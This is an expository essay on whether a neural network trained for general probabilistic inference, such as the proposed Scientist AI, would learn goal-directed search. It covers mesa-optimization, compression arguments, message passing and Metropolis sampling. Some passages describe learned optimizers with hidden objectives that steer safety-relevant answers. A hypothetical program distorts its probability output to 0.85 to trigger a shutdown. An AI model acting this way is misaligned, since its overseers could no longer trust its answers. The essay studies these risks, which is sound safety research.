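# Why a General-Purpose Inference Procedure Need Not Be Goal-Directed Search

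## Posteriors, search, and the question about learned inference

Probabilistic inference means working out how likely an answer is given some evidence. Programmers can write the calculation by hand, or they can train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, until its outputs come close to the right probabilities. This training scores only the outputs, so it leaves open how the network computes them. AI safety researchers disagree about what a network would learn if it had to handle any dataset and any question. Some expect it to learn to search for whatever scores best on an internal objective, and fear that such a network could end up with aims of its own. Others think a network can be just as general without searching for anything.

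Part of the trouble is that people in the field use "optimizer" for a chess engine, a guided missile and the routine that fits a line to data points.

### From a prior to a prediction

Suppose the engineers at a factory have three theories of why a machine has started to vibrate. Before they look at the sensor readings, they give the first theory a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. These are the priors. Each theory also implies how likely the readings were: 0.16 on the first theory, 0.28 on the second and 0.20 on the third. These are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule combines the two sets of numbers. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$,

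$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')}.$$

The three products of prior and likelihood are 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05, which sum to 0.20. Dividing each by that total gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. These are the posterior probabilities, the probabilities of the hypotheses given the evidence.

The engineers want to know whether the machine will fail this week. The first theory predicts that it won't, and the other two predict that it will. The posterior predictive is the probability of an answer averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, so the probability of failure is 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.60. An engineer who trusted only the most probable theory would call the machine safe, although it is more likely than not to fail.

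*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a kind of AI built on Bayesian inference that would average over explanations rather than pick one. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the system is meant to output the averaged probability of harm, whereas ordinary training may settle on either explanation and be confidently wrong. The proposal also gives simpler theories higher priors, halving a theory's prior for each extra bit needed to write it down.

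### Why train a network to do the sum

With three theories the sum takes a few seconds. But a fuller theory of the machine might specify whether each of thirty parts is worn or sound, which gives about a billion combinations. With three hundred parts there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and the denominator of Bayes' rule has a term for every one. Bengio and colleagues give an everyday example. It is easy to say how likely grass is to be wet if it is raining, but to say how likely rain is given wet grass, one has to add up the other ways grass can get wet, including snow, sleet and an unmentioned sprinkler. Questions usually leave most of the relevant facts unstated, and an exact answer has to sum over all the possibilities for those facts.

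Sampling is one standard way around this. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods move from one hypothesis to another so that, in the long run, they visit each in proportion to its posterior probability. They can be slow, and can stay near one cluster of good hypotheses while missing another.

Amortized inference shifts computation to training. Developers train a network once, using a lot of compute, and it then returns approximate posteriors or predictions directly instead of working out each case from scratch. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit with objects that move on different planets. Each planet has its own gravitational constant, but Newton's laws hold on all of them, so a learner that has learned the laws needs only a few observations to adapt to a new planet.

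The factory example shows how a network can come to output a posterior predictive that nobody has computed for it. Let a simulator draw a theory according to the priors, generate readings from that theory, and record whether the machine fails. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 follow the first theory, and 16 per cent of those, or 800, produce the readings that the engineers saw. The second theory contributes 700 matching runs and the third 500. So among the 2,000 runs with these readings, the machine fails in 1,200. Now train a network to take in readings and output a probability of failure $p$, with a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. For these readings the average penalty is

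$$-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln (1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.60$. There it comes to about 0.67, against 0.98 for an overconfident $p = 0.9$. An output of zero, which is what the most probable theory taken alone would recommend, costs an infinite penalty the first time a machine fails.

Mittal and colleagues write the general version as a choice of weights $\gamma$ that minimises the average loss $L(y, f_\gamma(x, D))$, where $D$ is a whole dataset, $x$ a query about it and $y$ the true answer. Because the dataset is an input, the same network has to handle a new one every time. The objective measures how well outputs match recorded answers and doesn't depend on what anyone later does with a prediction.

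It also does very little to determine the method. Any internal procedure that outputs 0.60 for these readings gets the same penalty, whether it sums over theories, imitates a sampler or looks up a stored answer. Mittal and colleagues note that in networks of this type it is hard even to tell which part of the internal activity encodes the dataset and which part encodes the prediction.

### What makes a system an optimizer

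Most of this debate starts from the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It requires a system to search internally through a space of candidates, such as possible outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system".

Each of the three conditions excludes some systems. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no search; its designer did the optimizing. An image classifier has low error because of its training, and it generally doesn't compare candidates while it runs. A planning program meets all three conditions because it lists possible plans, predicts where each leads and returns one that scores well. A network's training algorithm also meets them, since it searches over possible weights for those that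 lower the loss.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by what its behaviour achieves. This makes it hard to tell from a trained network's answers whether it is an optimizer, because two networks can give identical answers when only one of them is an optimizer.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that a training algorithm may find a network that is itself an optimizer. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer; a plainer name is learned optimizer. The term describes the whole network and the kind of algorithm it runs, not a small agent inside it. The case is worrying because nobody wrote the network's internal objective. Training keeps any objective that produces good results on the training tasks, and several may do so equally well. In the paper's example, a maze-running program is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is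 red. The program may learn to head for doors or for red things. The difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and a red object that isn't a door.

The definition is widely used, but Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. They add in a footnote that their real concern is a system that pushes toward some coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for this.

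*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) took up that gap within months by splitting optimization into two clusters. In selection, a routine such as simulated annealing constructs a candidate, gets a score for it, tries another, and after many rounds outputs a single choice. Bad candidates waste time but do no other harm. In control, a system such as a heat-seeking missile can't go back and try a different path, and every adjustment changes which adjustments are available next. The missile may steer by fixed formulae, without any list of candidates. Thermostats and plants also work by control, and Demski describes a plant as a very complex thermostat whose target isn't written down in any one place.

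The 2019 definition covers only selection. Demski doesn't call that a mistake, but he thinks things start to look like agents before they contain a search. A control process can also contain selection. A chess program has to play one game well, which is a control problem, and it does so by searching through thousands of possible moves at each turn. Demski says he can't formally separate the two. The best criterion he finds is that only the final result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. Natural selection is a counterexample, because evolution is clearly selection but happens in real time, with no separate final output.

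Finding no internal search in a learned inference system wouldn't be enough to show that the system isn't steering events. A large collection of learned rules could push events in one direction without comparing options. Demski thinks such a system might be severely misaligned, though he expects it would not turn against its operators through explicit planning.

### General, searching, goal-directed

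The word "optimizer" conflates three properties that don't always occur together. The factory machine is enough to distinguish them if we imagine three programs that all receive the engineers' readings.

One procedure applies Bayes' rule and outputs 0.60. It is general in that it accepts any list of theories with priors and likelihoods. It computes a number for each theory, then adds these numbers up rather than returning a theory because its number is high.

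Another program outputs the first theory because its posterior, 0.40, is the highest. This is search in the full 2019 sense, because the program compares candidates using an explicit objective. But that objective concerns fit to the evidence, so given the same evidence, the program would return the same theory even if the factory no longer existed.

A last program works out that the managers will shut the line down if they see a probability above 0.8, and outputs 0.85 because it scores a shutdown highest. This program is goal-directed because it selects its output for the outcome it expects that output to bring about in the world. It also has reach, meaning that the effects it selects for extend past the answer to the present query, in this case to whether a factory runs. It need not be general, and could be a crude script that handles one machine and one set of managers.

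Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness similarly. A goal-directed system "breaks an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. In their view, a classifier trained on the logarithmic penalty described above has no such preference, because the penalty depends only on how well its predictions match what was observed. If its developers count errors on one class double, it does have a preference. The chess engine also shows that a system can search extensively for a way to achieve a goal and still act only within a game. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search methods carry over to the real world.

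So an argument that a general inference system would be dangerous must show that generality brings search with it, and then that the search has an objective about the world, with effects beyond the query. According to the compression argument, training favours short programs, and the shortest program for varied tasks is a general algorithm. This bears mainly on the first step.

### Why the question has become practical

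The three-way distinction matters mainly because some researchers plan to build powerful systems out of learned inference. One such plan is the Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues set out in 2025. It has two main components. A world model proposes causal theories of the observed data, weighted by an approximate posterior. A neural network called the inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and outputs the probability of Y given X, approximating the posterior predictive. Its developers can train it largely on synthetic examples from the world model, and it keeps no memory between queries. A later overview, *The Scientist AI* by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the parts as a generator, which is free to propose hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns the probabilities and must approve the generator's output. The generator may produce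 misleading or self-serving arguments, but the estimator has to be neutral.

The safety of the design therefore depends on that one network. Bengio and colleagues hold that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness, and they mean to keep the intelligence, restrict the affordances and remove the goals. They acknowledge that restricting affordances has limits, because people act on the network's answers, and a network with preferences about the world could exert influence through those answers. They expect no such preferences mainly because each well-posed query has exactly one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects. This argument holds at the exact optimum of training, but a real network stops short of that optimum, and how its errors are distributed depends on the algorithm it has learned. *Safety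 from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the design but lists an inner optimizer in the network's weights as a remaining concern.

In September 2026, LawZero (2026), the organisation developing the Scientist AI, announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to the plan.

Researchers have defended three views of what an inference network like this would learn. Some argue that having to handle every dataset with a limited number of weights pushes training toward a general search procedure, and so toward a learned optimizer. Others reply that message passing, sampling and regression are also general methods, and that they compute probabilities without ranking outcomes. A third group rejects the distinction between inference and optimization, arguing that they are two descriptions of the same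 mathematics and that a system good at one can readily do the other.

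## The case that compression produces learned search

Hubinger and colleagues gave the standard form of the argument that training will produce learned optimizers. Some tasks demand complex behaviour, and training algorithms tend to favour simple programs over complicated ones that perform equally well. So when a simple program can generate the complex behaviour as it runs, training should favour it over a program that has all the behaviour spelled out in advance. A program that searches for good answers is one example. Training only has to build in the search procedure, and the network then uses it to find the right behaviour in each case.

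### A short program for a long table

Picture a maze with 20 gates, each either open or shut, and let a route consist of eight left-or-right turns. It takes 20 bits to describe the gates and 8 bits to describe a route. One way to handle every case is a table that lists a route for each of the 1,048,576 possible settings of the gates. Its length is

$$2^{20} \times 8 = 8{,}388{,}608 \text{ bits}.$$

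A program could instead store a map of the maze, test all 256 routes against the current state of the gates, score each route by how near it gets to the exit, and return the best. A programmer might fit that into a few thousand bits. At 4,000 bits, it would be about 2,000 times shorter than the table. With ten more gates, the table grows to 8.6 billion bits, while the program needs only a slightly larger map. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI systems, refers to this kind of growth when it claims that encoding behaviour directly would take exponentially more parameters than searching for it.

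The program is shorter than the table but takes more computation to run, because it tests 256 routes where the table needs a single look-up. It also works only because one rule, to get as near the exit as possible, generates every entry in the table. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on random noise would be unlikely to gain from compression, since noise follows no such rule. Tic-tac-toe doesn't need search either, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Chess, Go and shogi suit the argument much better. Each has a vast number of positions, and one strategy, looking ahead through possible moves with some guidance about which to examine, works for all of them.

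If the pressure for short programs is strong enough, the training tasks needn't even vary. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training on a single long maze. Suppose the route through it has 10,000 left-or-right turns with no pattern to them. Storing that route takes 10,000 bits, but a general maze-solver still takes only a few thousand. Training could then produce a network that solves every maze, although it was trained on only one.

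### Why training might favour short programs

Developers often penalise large weights or make a network reuse the same weights in several places, and both push the network toward simplicity. Its limited size does too, because a compact method leaves room to improve performance elsewhere. John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) adds that if a behaviour depends on only some of a network's weights, the others can vary freely without affecting it. More settings of the whole network then produce that behaviour, so training is more likely to land on one of them.

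To see how strong this effect could be, suppose a network's weights take up 1,000 bits. A behaviour that fixes 100 bits leaves 900 free, so $2^{900}$ settings produce it. A behaviour that fixes 200 bits has only $2^{800}$ settings. Picking settings at random would therefore produce the first behaviour $2^{100}$ times as often as the second, or about $10^{30}$ times.

A bias of this sort has some experimental support. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical discussion of simplicity in prediction, describes work by Mingard and colleagues on networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. When the weights are random, the probability of getting a function $f$ roughly tracks $2^{-\tilde{K}(f)}$, where $\tilde{K}$ measures how well a standard compression algorithm can shorten the function's description. Ten extra bits of complexity would make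 a function about a thousand times rarer. The result holds for certain networks under certain conditions. It also concerns the simplicity of functions, so two algorithms that compute the same function get the same score whether or not either searches.

### Why variety matters

Hubinger and colleagues also have a small model of how varied tasks strengthen the pull toward search. They measure optimization in bits, with one bit for each halving of the set of candidates, so narrowing 1,024 options to one takes ten bits. Training has $P$ bits to spend, and the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a completely different response. Bits spent on tuning responses directly have to be divided among all $N$ situations. Alternatively, training can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that performs $x$ bits of search whenever it runs, and the network can aim all of that search at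 the situation in front of it. Each situation then receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. The model assumes that training settles on the value of $x$ that makes this sum largest.

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and each bit of search takes ten bits to build. With five kinds of situation, direct tuning gives each 200 bits, while putting everything into search gives each 100. With a hundred kinds, direct tuning gives each only 10 bits, while search still gives each 100. The two are equal at ten kinds of situation, and beyond that search gives more.

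Evolution is the standard illustration. Plants mostly follow fixed responses that natural selection tuned over many generations, and these have to be simple because they are used in a huge range of conditions. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do on the spot, and humans can do so even in places unlike any their ancestors met. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy that wouldn't hold up under close scrutiny, but they think it shows that an optimizing process can produce another optimizer.

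*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls its formula a toy model, and readers questioned the formula's assumptions when this part of the paper appeared on a research forum as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. The formula assumes that a search routine takes the same effort to build in every environment. One reader objected that a useful routine has to contain a lot of knowledge about its environment, because many problems that are hopeless in general become easy once a solver knows their structure. The reply was that the effort does vary, but that environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need. Another reader questioned whether varied tasks require different policies at all, since the language model GPT-2 handled many tasks with the same policy of predicting text.

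Another argument for generality doesn't depend on the formula. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's essay, observed that a system can't have memorised the right response to a situation it has never met. If failure in such situations is fatal, only systems with some general way of solving problems will survive. Wentworth agreed that his essay had missed this.

### A routine that takes its problem as an input

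Wentworth defines a general-purpose search process by its inputs and outputs. It takes in a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It needn't handle every possible problem or evaluate many plans along the way. The search he expects doesn't look much like the maze program. He had found that people who doubted the compression argument tended to picture search as producing complete candidates and throwing out the bad ones, which is usually very inefficient.

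He takes human planning as his model. Within a couple of years, someone he knew had built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. Evolution hadn't prepared anyone for those specific tasks. A person planning a trip to the grocer narrows the options one constraint at a time instead of listing whole trips and ranking them. There are a dozen shops, so the choice of shop can wait. Her calendar is nearly full, so she looks for a free slot first and then picks a shop close to wherever she'll be. Frozen food has to go straight home, which rules out most of the morning. Each step eliminates many plans without examining them individually.

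A search this economical relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look. But heuristics are specialised, and a network that needed a new set for every goal wouldn't have a general routine. Wentworth has two answers. The first is that general methods for generating heuristics exist. The best understood method is to drop most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier version and use its solution as a guide. If one ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest way out is a straight line, so straight-line distance suggests which corridors to try first. A*, a classic path-finding algorithm, uses such estimates.

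The other answer is that heuristics depend heavily on the environment and very little on the goal. For a busy person, looking for a free slot first works as well when planning a holiday as when planning a meeting. Straight-line distance helps a driver choose a route between most pairs of towns. Different goals run into the same few constraints, such as time, money and travel speed, so a network that had learned to deal with these constraints could apply that knowledge to many goals.

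Wentworth's argument also depends on recursion, in which a routine calls itself on smaller versions of its problem. A route-finder planning a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle might look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A routine that accepts any start and end point can solve this smaller problem by calling itself. If Seattle were built into the routine, the network would need separate machinery for each leg. A compact network should therefore have one routine that takes its goal as an input.

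He calls such a routine retargetable because giving it a different goal changes what it searches for. He thinks a system that acquired one might become more capable very quickly, especially if it had already learned many general heuristics. He also sees an opportunity for safety, because researchers who could find the routine inside a network might be able to replace its goal with one of their own.

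### Search on a fixed budget

Wentworth was partly answering an objection from two days earlier. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argued that the compression argument uses the wrong measure, because description length ignores running time. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Bogosort may well be the shortest sorting program, but it needs an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten items.

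Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts the weights of a network that does a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Vendrov imagines a network limited to 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and to 100 kilobytes of working memory. If working out where one plan leads takes 100 million of those operations, the network can check only 50 plans before it answers, but just ten yes-or-no choices make 1,024 plans. Checking plans also uses computation that could have gone into a better direct policy. Vendrov thinks that training might instead produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics, or something else that people have no good intuitions about. He suspects that search seems the natural solution to programmers because they like short programs, which save them time but take the computer longer to run.

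Hubinger and colleagues expected pressure for short descriptions to favour learned optimizers and pressure for short running times to work against them. They conjectured that the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can never be an optimizer. They also thought that most networks of their day were collections of tuned heuristics, because developers spent far more computation on training a network than on running it. A network with memory could spread a search over several steps, which would ease the limit on running time.

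The two sides also partly agree about evolution. A genome specifies a brain only indirectly and is small compared with it, so evolution strongly favors compression. Gradient descent sets each weight directly and has no such bottleneck. Vendrov allows that future training methods might introduce one, for instance if many computers had to train a single network over slow connections.

He also limits his argument to search, so gradient descent could still produce a network that steers toward an outcome as a thermostat does. He grants that search could win in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. A direct policy saves little or no computation there, so a preference for simplicity could favor search. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* had already devised a purer case. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of text, and after every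 turn the hash function SHA-256 replaces the string with one that bears no visible relation to it. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides who wins. It is hard to see how a rule of thumb could help. A critic who believed that heuristics could achieve any level of performance conceded the point and restricted his claim to realistic tasks, which he said he couldn't yet define.

Wentworth replied, in effect, that Vendrov had estimated the computation for an inefficient kind of search. A routine that can generate its own heuristics and break problems into parts can skip most of the possibilities. This changed Vendrov's mind considerably, and he commented under Wentworth's essay that general methods for producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect training to select something like A*, despite the extra computation. He accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent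 networks, which can apply the same weights repeatedly. This excluded transformers, the architecture behind most language models, which pass information once through a fixed stack of layers for each piece of output. The limit is looser for today's models that write out long chains of reasoning, because they run the whole stack many times before answering.

Vendrov still rejected the claim that gradient descent favours compact programs. He thought it finds networks with small weights, which need not have short descriptions. If GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, implemented a short program, he would expect researchers to be able to copy its abilities into a network ten or a hundred times smaller. But he said in 2022 that performance fell sharply after a reduction of about half. Lucius Bushnaq replied that discarding half the weights was already a large reduction. He also had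 some early mathematics suggesting that small weights and low complexity might be nearly the same requirement. Vendrov said his view depended on whether this was right. If it is, the bias towards small weights would supply the pressure towards compact programs that Wentworth's argument needs.

### What counts as search

Much of the exchange between Vendrov and Wentworth depended on what they meant by "search". Vendrov considered a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. A* and gradient descent are clear examples because they may evaluate millions on realistic problems, while a person who weighs a few dozen options is barely searching. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard way to solve simultaneous equations, calculates the answer without evaluating any candidates, so he thought it strange to call it search, as Wentworth's definition seemed to do. Wentworth replied that his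 definition excludes methods that work for only a few problems, and that general problem-solving is what matters for the argument about learned optimizers. Under a definition this wide, networks are more likely to learn something that counts as search, but finding it in a network would tell us less about that network.

The idea was still unsettled three months later, when *Searching for Search* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, looked for a way to detect learned search inside transformers. It concludes that "we don't even know what 'search' is". Algorithms such as A* clearly qualify, but people disagree about natural selection. An image classifier narrows an enormous range of possible pictures down to one label, layer by layer, but that doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization that worries anyone.

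The post suggests asking where a process gets its bits of optimization. Finding one solution among $2^N$ candidates takes $N$ bits, and a good description of the problem can supply many of them before the process evaluates any candidate. Chess masters remember positions well because they see groups of pieces as single units, and they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Constraints supply more bits, since a chess player facing a serious threat can ignore every plan that fails to deal with it. A network that worked this way might search through threats without ever representing a complete plan, so a researcher looking inside it for candidate plans would find none.

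*Searching for Search* also raises a difficulty for the compression argument. The maze program is short because a loop runs one scoring routine 256 times. A transformer has no loops within a single pass, and each layer has its own weights, so it has to learn and store a separate copy of a subroutine for each successive stage that needs it. A search algorithm that is short in an ordinary programming language could therefore be long in a transformer's weights.

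Some writers responded by tying learned optimizers less closely to search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares present networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. She has no time to look far ahead, so she relies on heuristics she developed over years of play in which she did. The post predicts that networks will contain approximate fragments of optimization of this sort. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that the most useful definition of a learned optimizer doesn't require explicit search.

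### From planners to predictors

Hubinger and colleagues wrote mostly about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. A reader of the forum version urged them to add that a pure predictor could also become a learned optimizer if its training data were diverse enough, since people building predictors might overlook the possibility. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) now presents this as part of the basic theory, stating that a learned optimizer can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that only predicts the next word.

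A network that estimates posteriors seems to fit the argument well, because almost every dataset it receives will be new. A hundred yes-or-no sensor readings have about $10^{30}$ possible combinations, so the network can't store an answer for each. By the reasoning above, training should favour a compact routine that works on all of them. People who hold this view expect that routine to be a search. In the factory, the network might search for the theory that best explains the vibration, or for the line of reasoning that best settles whether the machine will fail, and use the same routine on smaller questions as they arise.

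Answering questions about people may also produce learned search. People often act as optimizers, so a network that predicts them well has to reason about optimization, and Hubinger and colleagues think it could probably use the same machinery to do its own optimizing. One reader was unsure that this follows, because a system that can reason about photosynthesis can't thereby photosynthesize. He granted that arithmetic was a less clear case and that optimization might be different because it is so general.

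The objective of a learned search would have to match the training objective only on the training data, as with the red doors in the maze. Bengio and colleagues describe how such an inner optimizer could make the Scientist AI dangerous by giving generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that safety depends on. They reply that this pattern of errors would be very rare, an argument that doesn't require ruling out an inner optimizer.

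The argument is that, under certain conditions, a network that gives accurate posteriors will probably do so by searching for whatever scores well on an internal objective. The questions must be varied, the network must be large enough to hold a search routine, gradient descent must be able to reach that routine through a series of small improvements, and running it must not take too much compute. Nobody in this debate claims to have proved that a posterior-estimating network must become an optimizer. If one does, its internal objective may differ from accuracy, and on questions unlike those in training it would then give answers that score well on that objective, even where they are wrong.

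## The case that general inference is not search: message passing, sampling and regression

The compression argument gives a reason to expect one compact routine instead of an enormous table of answers, and a weaker reason to expect that routine to be a search. Critics can accept the first conclusion and deny the second, because statisticians and physicists have for decades used short, general procedures for computing probabilities, and some of these never choose a best candidate. The strength of this reply depends on what the procedures do at each step. Message passing, Metropolis sampling and linear regression are simple enough that we can see this by working through a small problem by hand.

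### Message passing along a chain

Suppose a bearing in the factory's machine is either worn or sound. A worn bearing tends to make the machine overheat, and overheating tends to set off an alarm. Let $X_1 = 1$ if the bearing is worn, $X_2 = 1$ if the machine is overheating and $X_3 = 1$ if the alarm is ringing, and let each be 0 otherwise. The bearing is worn with probability 0.22. The machine overheats with probability 0.9 if the bearing is worn and 0.1 if it is sound. The alarm rings with probability 0.8 if the machine is overheating and 0.2 if it isn't. The alarm is now ringing, and the engineers want to know whether the bearing is worn.

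Message passing works backwards from the evidence. For each state of the bearing, it adds up the ways in which the alarm could have come to ring, with the machine cool or overheating:

$$m(0) = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26, \qquad m(1) = 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.74.$$

This pair of numbers is the message from $X_2$ to $X_1$, and it contains everything the rest of the chain implies about the bearing. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.78 × 0.26 = 0.2028 for a sound bearing and 0.22 × 0.74 = 0.1628 for a worn one. The two products add up to 0.3656, so the probability of a worn bearing is 0.1628 / 0.3656, or 0.445, and the bearing is more likely sound than worn.

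Now change one operation. Wherever the program added two products, let it keep only the larger one. The message becomes 0.18 and 0.72, and multiplying by the priors gives scores of 0.1404 and 0.1584. The worn bearing now comes out ahead, although it is the less probable of the two. All four combinations are few enough to list:

| Bearing | Machine | Prior × likelihood | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
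| Sound | Cool | 0.1404 | 0.384 |
| Sound | Overheating | 0.0624 | 0.171 |
| Worn | Cool | 0.0044 | 0.012 |
| Worn | Overheating | 0.1584 | 0.433 |

Max-product, the version that takes maxima, correctly finds the most probable single explanation, which is a worn bearing in an overheating machine. Sum-product, the version that adds, correctly finds that the bearing is more likely to be sound, because two explanations include a sound bearing and their combined probability is higher.

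Max-product counts as search because it compares candidate explanations, drops those with lower scores and returns the best, scoring each by its fit to the evidence. Sum-product adds up the contributions of all the explanations without judging which is better. For example, a sound bearing in an overheating machine is a fairly poor explanation of the alarm, but sum-product still includes its contribution of 0.0624 in the total. Without that contribution, the bearing would look more likely worn than sound.

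Its efficiency comes from the rule of school algebra that $ab + ac = a(b + c)$. The left side takes two multiplications and the right side takes one. Applied over and over, this saving is enormous. For a machine with 300 parts linked in a chain, message passing needs only 299 messages of two numbers each, or roughly 1,200 multiplications, instead of a separate term for every combination. In general, the message about a variable $X$ that a table $g$ links to variables $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ is

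$$\mu_X(x) = \sum_{y_1,\dots,y_n} g(x, y_1, \dots, y_n)\, \mu_{Y_1}(y_1) \cdots \mu_{Y_n}(y_n).$$

The information theorists Srinivas Aji and Robert McEliece showed in 2000 that the same scheme works for any pair of operations that obey the same algebraic laws, and named it the generalized distributive law. Maximum and multiplication qualify, since $\max(ab, ac) = a \max(b, c)$ when $a$ isn't negative. So do minimum and addition, with which the scheme finds the shortest route through a network. With "or" and "and", it determines whether any combination of values satisfies a list of constraints.

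Message passing is general because the tables, the evidence and the query are all inputs. The program stays the same length whether it diagnoses a bearing or decodes a radio signal. The argument for learned search relied on this kind of compactness, which message passing achieves without any search. But the generalized distributive law also gives that argument some support. If the same short program can find routes as well as compute posteriors, a network that had learned to do one would need to change very little to do the other.

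No entry in the tables makes one outcome better or worse than another, although the variables may well describe outcomes in the world. This would still be true if the engineers added a variable for whether the machine fails. If they swapped the labels "worn" and "sound" throughout, the two output probabilities would swap places and nothing else would change.

Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2002) note in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms* that message passing is exact when the graph of variables is a tree, meaning it has no loops, and only approximate otherwise. This matters for any claim about handling every dataset, because many problems from computer vision, error-correcting codes and statistical physics fit the format but contain loops. They also connect the points where the messages stop changing to the stationary points of free energy,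 a quantity from physics, which is one reason some researchers refuse to separate inference from optimization.

### Sampling in proportion to the posterior

When every variable affects every other, there may be no useful chain or tree to pass messages along. *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines* (Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues, 1953) addresses a problem like this. Calculating the pressure of a substance from the behaviour of its molecules meant averaging over all possible arrangements of a few hundred particles. An arrangement with energy $E$ has weight $e^{-E/kT}$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Placing the particles at random and weighting each result doesn't work when they are tightly packed, because almost every random arrangement has negligible weight.

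Their method starts from any arrangement of particles and repeatedly moves one particle by a small random amount. If the move lowers the energy, the program accepts it. If the move raises the energy by $\Delta E$, the program accepts it with probability $e^{-\Delta E/kT}$ and otherwise puts the particle back. Whether or not it accepted the move, the program then records the current arrangement and goes on to the next particle. The average over all the records approaches the correct average. On the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos, one round of attempted moves for 224 particles took about three minutes, and a single point on the pressure curve took four to five hours.

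The same rule samples from a posterior if the weight of a hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood. Jorgensen, in *Perspective on "Equation of state calculations by fast computing machines"*, states it compactly: from state $i$, accept a proposed state $j$ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p_j}{p_i}\right).$$

The program uses only the ratio of two weights, so it never has to compute the denominator of Bayes' rule, a sum that becomes impossible to compute with hundreds of parts. In the original factory example, the three theories of the vibration had weights of 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05. A program that is at the first theory would accept a move to the second with probability 0.875 and a move to the third with probability 0.625.

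A two-state example shows why this works. Suppose a light state has weight 1, a heavy state has weight 3, and the program always proposes switching. It accepts every switch from the light state and a third of those from the heavy state. If 1,000 of 4,000 steps start in the light state and 3,000 in the heavy one, then all 1,000 from the light state lead to the heavy state, and a third of the 3,000, also 1,000, lead back. The program therefore keeps spending 25 per cent of its time in the light state and 75 per cent in the heavy one, in proportion to their weights. With a different starting split, more moves would leave the over-visited state than enter it until the balance was restored. Metropolis and colleagues proved their method correct with a general version of this argument.

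In the other 2,000 steps, the program rejects the move and records the heavy state again. Without these repeats, the record would alternate between light and heavy, wrongly giving each state 50 per cent.

This procedure looks much more like search than message passing does. It generates candidates, scores them on an explicit quantity and favors higher scores, but it never settles on one candidate. A program that accepted only improvements would move to the heavy state and stay there. If the light state is the hypothesis that the machine will fail, this greedy program would put the probability of failure at zero. The Metropolis program gives the correct answer of 0.25 because it sometimes returns to the lower-scoring state and spends a quarter of its steps there.

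Under the 2019 definition, which requires looking for candidates that score high, people could reasonably disagree about whether Metropolis sampling counts as an optimizer. It clearly isn't goal-directed. Its scores are priors and likelihoods, so they concern fit to the evidence, and the program would visit the same hypotheses in the same proportions even if everyone planned to ignore the result. The method is general because it needs only a way to propose changes and a way to compute a weight for any one hypothesis. The original rule required that a move and its reverse be proposed with equal probability, and Lopes (2026), in *Top 10 most cited MCMC papers, chronologically*, credits W. K. Hastings with removing that requirement in 1970.

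There is also a mathematical result that separates sampling from optimization. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, studied a sampler whose steps have the form

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - h\,\nabla U(x_k) + \xi_k,$$

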